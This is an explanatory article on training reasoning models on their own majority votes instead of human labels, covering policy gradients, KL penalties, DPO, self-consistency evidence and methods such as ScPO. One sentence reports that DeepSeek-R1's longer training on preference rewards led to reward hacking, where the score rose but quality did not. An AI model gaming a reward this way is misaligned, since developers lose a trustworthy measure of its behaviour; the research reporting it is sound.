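# Training Reasoning Models on Their Own Consistency Instead of Human Labels

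## How reasoning models are trained, and which human labels are to be replaced

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of steps before its final answer. Much of that training uses problems whose answers people already know. The model attempts each problem many times, and its developers reinforce the attempts that end in the right answer. Since about 2025, several research groups have tried to do without the known answers. They have the model answer each question many times, then train it on its most common answer as though that answer were correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider family of methods "unsupervised RLVR", where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

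Such methods remove the need for only some human inputs, though researchers often call them label-free. It is easier to see which inputs remain once we know how ordinary training works.

### Rollouts, rewards and the policy gradient

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It generates a response by randomly drawing tokens from these probabilities, one at a time, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A complete response, including its reasoning and final answer, is called a rollout. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

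Each rollout receives a number, the reward. In the simplest case the reward $r(y)$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the aim is to raise the average reward. That average is just the accuracy of a single sampled answer, or pass@1. The policy gradient is the standard way to raise it:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad A(y) = r(y) - \text{average reward on } x$$

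Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes rollout $y$ more likely. The advantage $A(y)$ sets the size of the step and whether it goes in that direction or the opposite one. Rollouts that score above the average for their prompt become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which estimates the average reward from a group of rollouts on the same question and divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO also clips the update to remove the benefit of changing a rollout's probability by a very large amount in one step.

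Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Five rollouts end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, and the correct answer is 15. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts, including those in any faulty steps, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

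If all eight rollouts had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains, a group in which most rollouts get the same score contributes almost nothing to the update, whether those rollouts are right or wrong. Under this scheme, the model therefore learns very little from questions far beyond its ability, even with a perfect answer key.

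The method works well where an answer key exists. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. The model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The KL penalty

Nothing in the plain policy gradient limits how far the model can travel from where it started. Developers often add a limit by maximising

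$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the current model. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the current model produces responses that the reference copy would rarely have produced. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

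*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the penalty to keep the trained model from moving too far from the original. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a learned reward is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the model moves too far. They add that the penalty keeps responses varied. Both points also apply to a reward based on a model's agreement with itself, which may be a decent guide to correctness for the starting model but a poor one for the trained model.

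In practice the penalty is often weak. DeepSeek-AI set $\beta$ to 0.001, as did *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), one of the first papers to train on majority votes in a running loop. With that value, a gain of 0.1 in average reward offsets a divergence of 100 natural-log units in the objective above. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's movement but did not keep it near its starting point. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) used no KL term.

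### Learning from preferences

Many requests have no answer to match. Nobody can mark a bedtime story right or wrong, though people can say which of two stories they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into a reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, fitted so that the gap between two scores predicts which response a person would choose:

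$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Finally, the company used reinforcement learning to train the model to raise that score, with a KL penalty. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the human data made up for the model being more than 100 times smaller.

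Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. For any reward, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has a known form: the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one. Turning that formula around expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

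$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is how many times likelier the response is under the current model than under the reference copy.

DPO trains the model to make the chosen response more likely than it was in the reference model and the rejected one less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. At the start, both ratios of the model's probability to the reference model's are 1, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With $\beta$ = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO has become a standard alternative to RLHF for models with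 downloadable weights.

### Three human inputs

RLVR compares each answer with a stored correct answer, or runs each program against stored tests, instead of using a reward model. A stored correct answer that comes from outside the model is called a gold label. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 this way on 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The company left out mathematical proofs because it was too hard to determine whether they were correct.

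People can contribute to training in at least three ways. They can supply the prompts, the correct answers, or judgements about which response is better. Training methods differ in which of these they need.

| Method | Prompts | Correct answers | Preference judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | From people | Example responses, in the first phase only | From people |
| RLVR | From people | From people, as answers or tests | Not used |
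| Majority-vote training | Usually from people | Replaced by the model's most common answer | Not used |

The "label-free" method in the bottom row still relies on human work. Shafayat et al. trained on collections such as DAPO, which holds 17,398 problems, most of them from a website for competition mathematics. People wrote those problems and picked them for having one short, checkable answer; the experimenters then withheld the answers. That selection is a kind of supervision that questions from ordinary users would lack. He et al. point out that voting also needs a rule for extracting the final answer and deciding when two answers match, and many tasks outside mathematics have no such rule. They also describe systems that need no human-written prompts, because one model writes problems for another to solve. One of these, R-Zero, rewards the problem-writing model for questions that leave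 the solver about 50% confident.

"Label-free" describes only the data the training loop uses while it runs, not the model's earlier training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the other early paper on majority-vote training, applied the method to several models that had already been through extensive post-training.

Preference data can have the same ambiguity. For the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, DeepSeek-AI built a helpfulness reward model from 66,000 pairs of responses, but an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the pairs, scoring each one four times. The company used preference rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

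### Why replace the labels

The first reason to replace human labels is their cost. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts a stored answer as human supervision even when a program does the marking, because every new task needs a new answer. Those answers are expensive in specialist fields. Zuo and colleagues argue that labelling at the scale reinforcement learning needs is becoming impractical as tasks grow in number and difficulty.

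The second reason, which would hold even if labels were free, is that people cannot reliably check work beyond their own ability. Experts can therefore write reliable answer keys only for problems up to about their own level. Shafayat and colleagues start from the premise that superhuman performance will require training on problems whose solutions no human may know.

Experiments can settle whether majority votes are as good as gold labels far more easily than whether the method would keep working on problems for which people can't write an answer key. This comparison requires gold labels, so the usual benchmarks consist of problems that somebody has already solved. Success on them shows that a lab could have saved the cost of the answer key. Extending that result to problems without one is an extrapolation. It may be reasonable, but a good score on competition mathematics is fairly weak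 evidence for it.

### The loop

Most of the methods share a cycle of five steps.

1. **Sample.** The current model produces a group of rollouts for each prompt in a batch.
2. **Compare.** A program extracts the final answers and counts how many rollouts agree on each.
3. **Assign a pseudo-label.** The most common answer takes the place of the gold label. A rollout that matches it gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0.
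4. **Update.** The policy gradient, or another training rule, changes the model's parameters.
5. **Repeat.** The changed model produces the next group of rollouts, and so the next pseudo-labels.

Shafayat and colleagues used 16 prompts per step and 32 rollouts per prompt. Zuo and colleagues took the vote over 64 rollouts and trained on 32 of them. Some methods compute the reward from the model's token probabilities instead of comparing answers. The update rule can also change. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs majority votes with DPO, whose loss requires a chosen and a rejected response but does not require a person to choose between them.

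The earlier example shows why step 3 matters. Five of the eight rollouts ended in 12, so 12 becomes the pseudo-label. The average reward is now 5/8, each rollout that ended in 12 gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each of the others gets −1.29. The two correct rollouts had an advantage of +1.73 under the gold label, but the update now makes them less likely. If 12 had been the right answer, the vote and the gold label would have given the same update. As Wilson and colleagues note, the two kinds of training differ only on prompts where the majority is wrong.

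Step 5 makes the loop online, meaning that each update changes the model that produces the next labels. In offline training, the labels are set beforehand, so a wrong label doesn't lead to more wrong labels. In an online loop, a better model can produce better labels, but training on wrong labels can also make the model produce more of them. In the worst case, training ends in collapse, where the model's answers agree almost perfectly but are wrong.

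Continual training, in which the loop keeps running on fresh prompts, is more demanding than the setting behind much of the early evidence, where a model trains for a limited time on a small fixed set. On AIME 2024, for instance, Zuo and colleagues ran 80 episodes of training on one set of 30 problems. A method could do well in that setting and still fail as a way of training a model indefinitely.

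### Two senses of alignment

Ouyang and colleagues used "aligned" to mean that a model behaves as people want, rather than that its answers are correct. They wanted a model that acts on the user's intentions, which they broke down into being helpful, honest and harmless. Their main measure was how often contractors preferred its responses. They noted that the model was aligned to the wishes of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

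Self-generated labels might be able to replace one kind of human label but not the other. A model's vote on a mathematics problem can be compared with a correct answer, but its vote on which of two replies is better can be compared only with what people think. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

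## Agreement between samples as a sign of a correct answer

Majority-vote training borrows its signal from a method of answering questions that involves no training at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many rollouts per question and returned the answer that came up most often. They named the method self-consistency. If rollout $i$ of $n$ ends in the answer $a_i$, the returned answer is

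$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$. Researchers call this a majority vote even when the winning answer has well under half of the votes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B model got 56.5% right when it answered once, taking the most likely token at every step. Voting over 40 rollouts raised this to 74.4%.

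### How much voting still helps

Stronger models make fewer errors for a vote to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose from 98% with one response to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points at about 20 times the cost. Loo argues that routine voting has become wasteful.

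That may be right for anyone paying by the token, but the test is weak evidence that agreement has stopped being informative. A second model read the rollouts and picked the most consistent answer, which is not quite the same as counting votes. Loo ran Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so 0.4 points is a single question. Gemini 2.5 Pro made so few errors that its gain of 1.6 points removed four-fifths of them.

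*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) shows how much the gain from voting depends on the number of errors available to fix. On MATH-500, moving from one rollout to a vote over eight added 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four models that answered without a reasoning chain. The second gain is about three times as large, but voting recovered about 25% of the available errors in both groups.

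Majority votes are less accurate on harder problems. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open-weight reasoning models 150 problems from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. A vote over 16 rollouts was right 78.4% of the time on average, ranging from 69.6% for the weakest model to 84.2% for the strongest. If a training loop used these votes as pseudo-labels, about one in five would be wrong at the first step.

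### The argument for trusting a common answer

The case for treating a common answer as correct depends on rollouts being at least partly independent, correct reasoning converging on one answer, and wrong reasoning leading to many different ones.

Rollouts are independent in the narrow sense that the software draws each one separately, so an error in one cannot cause an error in the next. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed five sessions in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered each MATH-500 problem 256 times. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce, and the correlation attributed to the session was about 0.0007. But all of those draws come from one model, with one set of misconceptions. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a large jury is almost certain to be right if each juror is right more often than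 not and the jurors err independently. Sampling a model repeatedly is more like polling one juror many times, which gives an increasingly precise estimate of what that juror tends to say.

If a problem has one correct answer, correct rollouts converge on it almost by definition, provided that the program comparing them treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. Wang and colleagues proposed the more substantial hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, agree in their final answers more than incorrect ones do. The hypothesis requires a question with a single right answer, because good responses to an open-ended request, such as one for a bedtime story, may have nothing in common.

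Whether agreement indicates a correct answer therefore depends mostly on whether wrong answers scatter. For the small Llama model, they often did. A single rollout was right about 27% of the time and the vote 45% of the time, yet more than half of the rollouts were correct on only 20% of problems. By Bay and Yearick's count, then, over half of the successful votes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, where the correct answer won because the errors were split among different answers.

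### Two worked cases

Suppose that 40% of a model's rollouts on a problem are correct and that six wrong answers get 10% each. In 64 rollouts, the correct answer can expect about 26 votes and each wrong one about six. Now keep the correct share at 40%, but let a single wrong answer take 45% and let the remaining 15% scatter. The expected count is about 26 votes for the correct answer and 29 for its rival. The chance that the correct answer wins, with ties split evenly, is:

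| Rollouts in the vote | Six wrong answers at 10% each | One wrong answer at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 64 | about 99.9% | about 33% |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | about 4% |

Single-sample accuracy is the same in both columns. Voting makes the correct answer nearly certain to win when the errors scatter, but lowers accuracy when they cluster. With 64 rollouts, the clustered case is still close to a toss-up because the expected gap of three votes is small compared with its standard deviation of about seven. With more rollouts, the correct answer wins by chance less often.

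Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of rollouts grows, the vote converges to the model's most probable final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems for which the most probable answer is correct.

How fast this happens depends on the gap between the leading answers. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, bound the chance of a wrong vote when the correct answer is the most probable one:

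$$P(\text{wrong vote}) \le (m-1)\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_c} - \sqrt{p_w}\right)^2\right)^n$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the correct answer, $p_w$ that of its strongest rival, and $m$ the number of distinct answers. To derive the formula for one rival, we score each rollout +1 if it ends in the rival's answer, −1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The rival ties or wins only if the total score $S$ is at least zero. In that case $t^S$ is at least 1 for any $t > 1$, so the probability that the rival ties or wins is at most the average of $t^S$, which is $(p_w t + p_c/t + 1 - p_w - p_c)^n$. Setting $t = \sqrt{p_c/p_w}$ minimizes this average and gives the bracket in the formula. Summing over the $m-1$ wrong answers gives the bound.

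In the scattered case, the bracket equals 0.9, so the chance of a wrong vote over 64 rollouts is at most $6 \times 0.9^{64}$, or 0.7%. The true figure is nearer 0.1%. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, the same argument with the two answers swapped gives a bound on the chance that the correct answer wins. In the clustered case, that bracket is about 0.9985, so the wrong answer needs hundreds of rollouts to win reliably.

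The "most probable" answer here is the final answer with the highest total probability across all the reasoning that leads to it. It can differ from the answer in the single most likely response, which is how a vote can beat a single attempt. It also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* that temperature changes the distribution of answers. Low temperatures risk amplifying a model's biases, and high ones require very many samples before the vote settles.

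The winning answer's share of the vote is a poor guide to whether it is correct. The share is 40% when the vote is right and 45% when it is wrong, so a training loop that rewarded agreement would give the clustered problem the higher average score.

### How often wrong answers agree

A vote can fail because the model never produces the correct answer or because a wrong answer outvotes it. Li and Long sampled nine rollouts per MATH-500 problem from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, and the vote was wrong on 28.4% of problems. The correct answer appeared at least once but was outvoted on 6.6% of all problems, and it never appeared on the other 21.8%. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, were almost the same. Both models were limited to 1,024 tokens per response, which probably cut off some attempts that would have succeeded. On Ma and Zhang's contest problems, where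 the token limits were much higher, the correct answer was among the 16 rollouts in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong.

Ma and Zhang also drew eight fresh rollouts per problem from the same model, which directly tests whether agreement indicates correctness. At least five of the eight repeated the original vote in 76.5% of all cases, but in only 30.8% of those where the vote was wrong. These figures imply that a vote repeated by at least five rollouts was still wrong about 9% of the time. When all eight repeated it, the error rate was about 4%. Strong agreement is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct, at least for reasoning models on contest mathematics.

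Agreement between samples can be much weaker evidence of a correct answer in some settings. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. OpenAI's gpt-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, reached at least 80% agreement across 50 samples in 77% of cases, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. The samples came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and did not log the model version, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. In Ding's own rerun on 48 questions, with one fixed prompt and a logged version, gpt-4.1 was again more consistent than gpt-4.1-mini but no more accurate.

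On multiple-choice questions, errors can fall on only three wrong options, and a model may favour one because of its position in the list. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement depended on their position. Some errors may even come from outside any one company's training, since GPT models and the two smaller Claude models that Ding tested chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

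Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single samples with 64-sample votes on GPQA Diamond for two small models that do not use extended reasoning. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of questions, respectively. This can happen because a few large gains outweigh many small losses. If 10% of rollouts on a question are correct, a vote for the wrong answer lowers expected accuracy by only 10 points. If 40% are correct and the errors are scattered across different answers, the vote can raise it by 60 points.

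Althoubi found that reasoning made the errors of Alibaba's Qwen3 models cluster more, though one might expect them to scatter, since a long chain offers more places to go wrong. These models can answer with or without a reasoning chain using the same parameters. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong rollouts on the same problem give the same wrong answer. In the worked cases above, this chance is 0.17 when the errors scatter and at least 0.56 when they cluster. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised it from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter one. It rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and both model sizes. Reasoning also makes a model wrong less often, which could have skewed the comparison towards harder problems, but the result held in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that the model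 got wrong repeatedly both with and without reasoning.

This weakens the premise that wrong answers scatter, and it does so for the models that majority-vote training is meant to improve. The effect so far is modest because there were fewer problems on which clustered errors could decide the vote. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the rollouts were correct fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the same comparisons. If training moved on to harder problems, clustered errors could decide the vote more often.

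The errors also seem to depend on how the model approaches a problem. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to compute the answer, and replaced the vote whenever at least six of them agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and did not turn any correct vote into a wrong one. Applying the same rule to eight more rollouts of ordinary reasoning gained only 0.15 points. However, a computer runs the programs, which adds evidence from outside the model, and Ma and Zhang did not separate the effect of running the code from that of approaching the problem differently.

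### Four signals a loop can use

Training methods turn agreement or certainty into a reward for each rollout. Suppose the model produces $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ for a prompt $x$, and $a_i$ is the final answer of $y_i$. In symbols, the majority-vote reward is

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

where $\hat{a}$ is again the most common answer.

**Soft agreement** replaces the all-or-nothing verdict with a share. A method called EMPO groups the rollouts into clusters with the same meaning and gives each rollout the relative size of its cluster, as He and colleagues set out:

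$$r_i = \frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

Here $C(y_i)$ is the cluster that contains $y_i$. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, so the rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are about +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68, compared with +0.77, −1.29 and −1.29 under a majority vote. Both versions reinforce the leading answer almost equally, and the soft version only spreads the penalty differently among the others. If 15 is correct, the update still makes it less likely.

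The average soft reward over the rollouts equals the sum of the squared cluster shares. That is 0.22 in the scattered case and more than 0.36 in the clustered one, so this reward too is higher where the leading answer is wrong. Its advantage is that grouping by meaning can handle short free-text answers, though the method used to decide which responses mean the same thing can make mistakes.

**Certainty rewards** use the model's token probabilities and need no comparison between rollouts. Three common versions are negative token entropy, self-certainty and sequence probability:

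$$r_{\text{ent}}(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} \pi_t(v)\log \pi_t(v)$$

$$r_{\text{cert}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad r_{\text{prob}}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_t(y_t)$$

In these formulas, $\pi_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, $V$ is its vocabulary, $|y|$ is the length of the response and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. Entropy is low when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, and self-certainty is high when the distribution is far from uniform. The divergence equals $-\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v \log \pi_t(v)$. It counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

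Yang and colleagues describe a version of the entropy reward that adds up $H_t$ without dividing by $|y|$, which favors shorter responses. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.2 scores −200, while one of 500 tokens with an average of 0.3 scores −150. The shorter response gets the higher reward even though the model was less certain on average. Sequence probability has the same bias in a stronger form. For example, 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of about $10^{-46}$.

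A more basic problem is that these rewards measure certainty about the next word, and most words in a chain of reasoning are not the answer. Bahuguna found that entropy averaged over a chain of about 600 tokens mostly measured fluency, since the one token that stated the answer hardly affected the average. Looking at that token alone did not help, because the preceding reasoning had already settled what the model would write. Even in rollouts whose answer differed from the most common one, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of at least 700 million to one over the next most likely letter.

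Direct comparisons also favour counting answers over weighting them by confidence. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin. When Qwen3-8B gave the answer token a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off but less likely to be correct with reasoning on. Weighting also brought no gain in the 2022 experiments, where PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with votes weighted by length-adjusted probability and 74.4% with a plain count.

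**Consistency across rephrased prompts** compares answers to different versions of a question. A method called Co-Reward gives a rollout one point for matching the most common answer to the original prompt and another for matching the most common answer to a rewording $x'$:

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat{a}(x)] + \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat{a}(x')]$$

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models on consistency, defines consistency more broadly, as a required relationship between a model's outputs on different inputs. Changing the input can expose errors that repeated sampling cannot. If a model picks option B because of its place in the list, every rollout on the original question may agree, but reordering the options will reveal the error. If a misconception leads to the same wrong answer under any rewording, that answer will still win the vote on both the original and the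 reworded question. The method also needs a rewording that leaves the correct answer unchanged, and in mathematics changing a single word can change the answer.

| Signal | Rollouts needed | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several | An answer that a program can extract and compare |
| Soft agreement | Several | A way to decide which responses mean the same |
| Certainty | One | The model's token probabilities |
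| Rephrased prompts | Several, over two or more versions | An extractable answer and a rewording that preserves it |

Certainty rewards are the only ones of the four that a program can compute for any text, including a bedtime story. A high score means that the story was predictable to the model, which isn't evidence that a child would enjoy it.

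## The training loop and how it compares with training on correct answers

A majority vote over many rollouts is usually more accurate than a single rollout, but the model has to generate all of them every time it answers a question. Majority-vote training aims to make one attempt by the trained model about as accurate as a vote by the original. Researchers have done this by training the model once to imitate the rollouts that reached the majority answer, by training it on preference pairs for a few rounds, and by using reinforcement learning with a new vote at every update.

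### One round of imitation

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the simplest design on PaLM-540B, the model from the original self-consistency experiments. They sampled 32 rollouts for each training question and kept every rollout that ended in the most common answer. In one of their examples, a family orders an appetizer for 10 dollars and four entrees at 20 dollars each, then tips 20%. Two rollouts arrive at 108 dollars and are kept, while another leaves out the appetizer, arrives at 96 and is discarded.

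They then fine-tuned PaLM to reproduce the surviving rollouts, minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each one, without checking whether any answer was correct. To keep the model from overfitting to one style of prompt, they put each rollout in four formats, with or without worked examples before the question and with or without the reasoning in the response.

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Both figures use voting at test time, so the gain is beyond what voting already provided. Accuracy also rose from 78.2% to 83.0% on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, and from 90.0% to 94.4% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. After training, a single rollout was about as accurate as the original model's vote, and more accurate on some tests.

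Training on every rollout that reached the most common answer gives some protection when that answer is wrong. On the GSM8K training questions, Huang and colleagues found that the most common answer tended to have fewer rollouts behind it when it was wrong. A question on which 30 of 32 rollouts agree contributes almost four times as many training examples as one on which eight agree, so doubtful labels have less influence on training.

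The design has two limits. The original model produces all the labels, so the improved model cannot correct them. Imitation also discards the losing rollouts, from which the model could have learned what to avoid.

### A few rounds of preference pairs

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, addressed both limits with a method they call ScPO. It trains on the losers as well as the winners, and the improved model votes again before the next round. For GSM8K and MATH, a larger collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn, a round went as follows:

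1. A model reads four example problems and writes a similar one. It does not have to supply the answer.
2. The current model produces $k = 8$ rollouts for each problem, and a program counts the votes $V(y)$ for the answer in each rollout $y$.
3. The program discards any problem whose leading answer has less than half of the votes. This also removes many of the generated problems that have no answer.
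4. One rollout with the most common answer becomes the chosen response $y^+$, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response $y^-$.
5. The model trains on these pairs for ten passes, and the result starts the next round.

The loss combines DPO with imitation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ScPO}} = -w(x)\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y^+)}{\rho(y^-)}\right) - \frac{\alpha\,w(x)}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

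The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the one in the DPO loss, with the model at the start of the round as the reference. DPO depends only on the ratio between the two responses, so its loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. The second term prevents this by rewarding a high probability for the chosen response. The weight $w(x)$ shrinks both terms when the vote was close. Prasad and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 1.

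In the earlier example with eight rollouts, the chosen response ends in 12, which had five votes, and the rejected one ends in 9, which had one. The weight is therefore (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. If 15 is correct, both responses in the pair are wrong and the two correct rollouts are not used. GRPO would have lowered the probability of those two rollouts directly, whereas ScPO lowers it only indirectly, by making 12 more likely. In the second round on GSM8K, Prasad and colleagues raised the voting threshold to 70%, which would have excluded this question from training.

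They had to raise the threshold because the model's answers agreed with each other more after each round. This also made it harder to find a rejected response, so they drew eight extra rollouts at a higher temperature. By the second round on GSM8K, the training set contained about 1,400 of the original problems and 5,100 written by a model.

Prasad and colleagues compared ScPO with several alternatives on Llama-3 8B, a base model from Meta. The table gives GSM8K accuracy after two rounds.

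| Training | Source of labels | One attempt | Vote over eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.2% | 51.8% |
| Preference pairs | A separate reward model | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Imitation, as in Huang and colleagues | The model's votes | 56.7% | 62.6% |
| ScPO | The model's votes | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| Preference pairs | Gold labels | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| ScPO with gold labels added | Votes and gold labels | 66.6% | 74.8% |

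When the model gave one answer per problem, ScPO came within 0.4 points of training on gold labels. It beat imitation by about seven points, which suggests that the losing rollouts are worth using, although the two methods also weight the problems differently. On MATH, where the model scored only 14.5% before training, ScPO added 5.3 points and again finished less than a point behind training on gold labels.

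The last row comes from a variant for training sets in which some problems have gold labels. On a labelled problem, the chosen response is a correct rollout, the rejected response is a wrong one, and the weight is 1. Unlabelled problems still use the vote. The variant beat training on gold labels alone by 2.35 points, but it also used 4,500 generated problems that the gold-only run lacked, which may explain much of the gain.

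ZebraLogic was a harder test for voting because each answer is a whole table. The solver uses clues about a row of houses to fill in every feature of every house. Rollouts rarely produce the same table, so Prasad and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per puzzle and in the first round accepted any table that appeared twice. ScPO raised the share of puzzles solved by the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B by 6.5 points, taking it past the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. However, only the test puzzles were public, and the training puzzles were variations on them.

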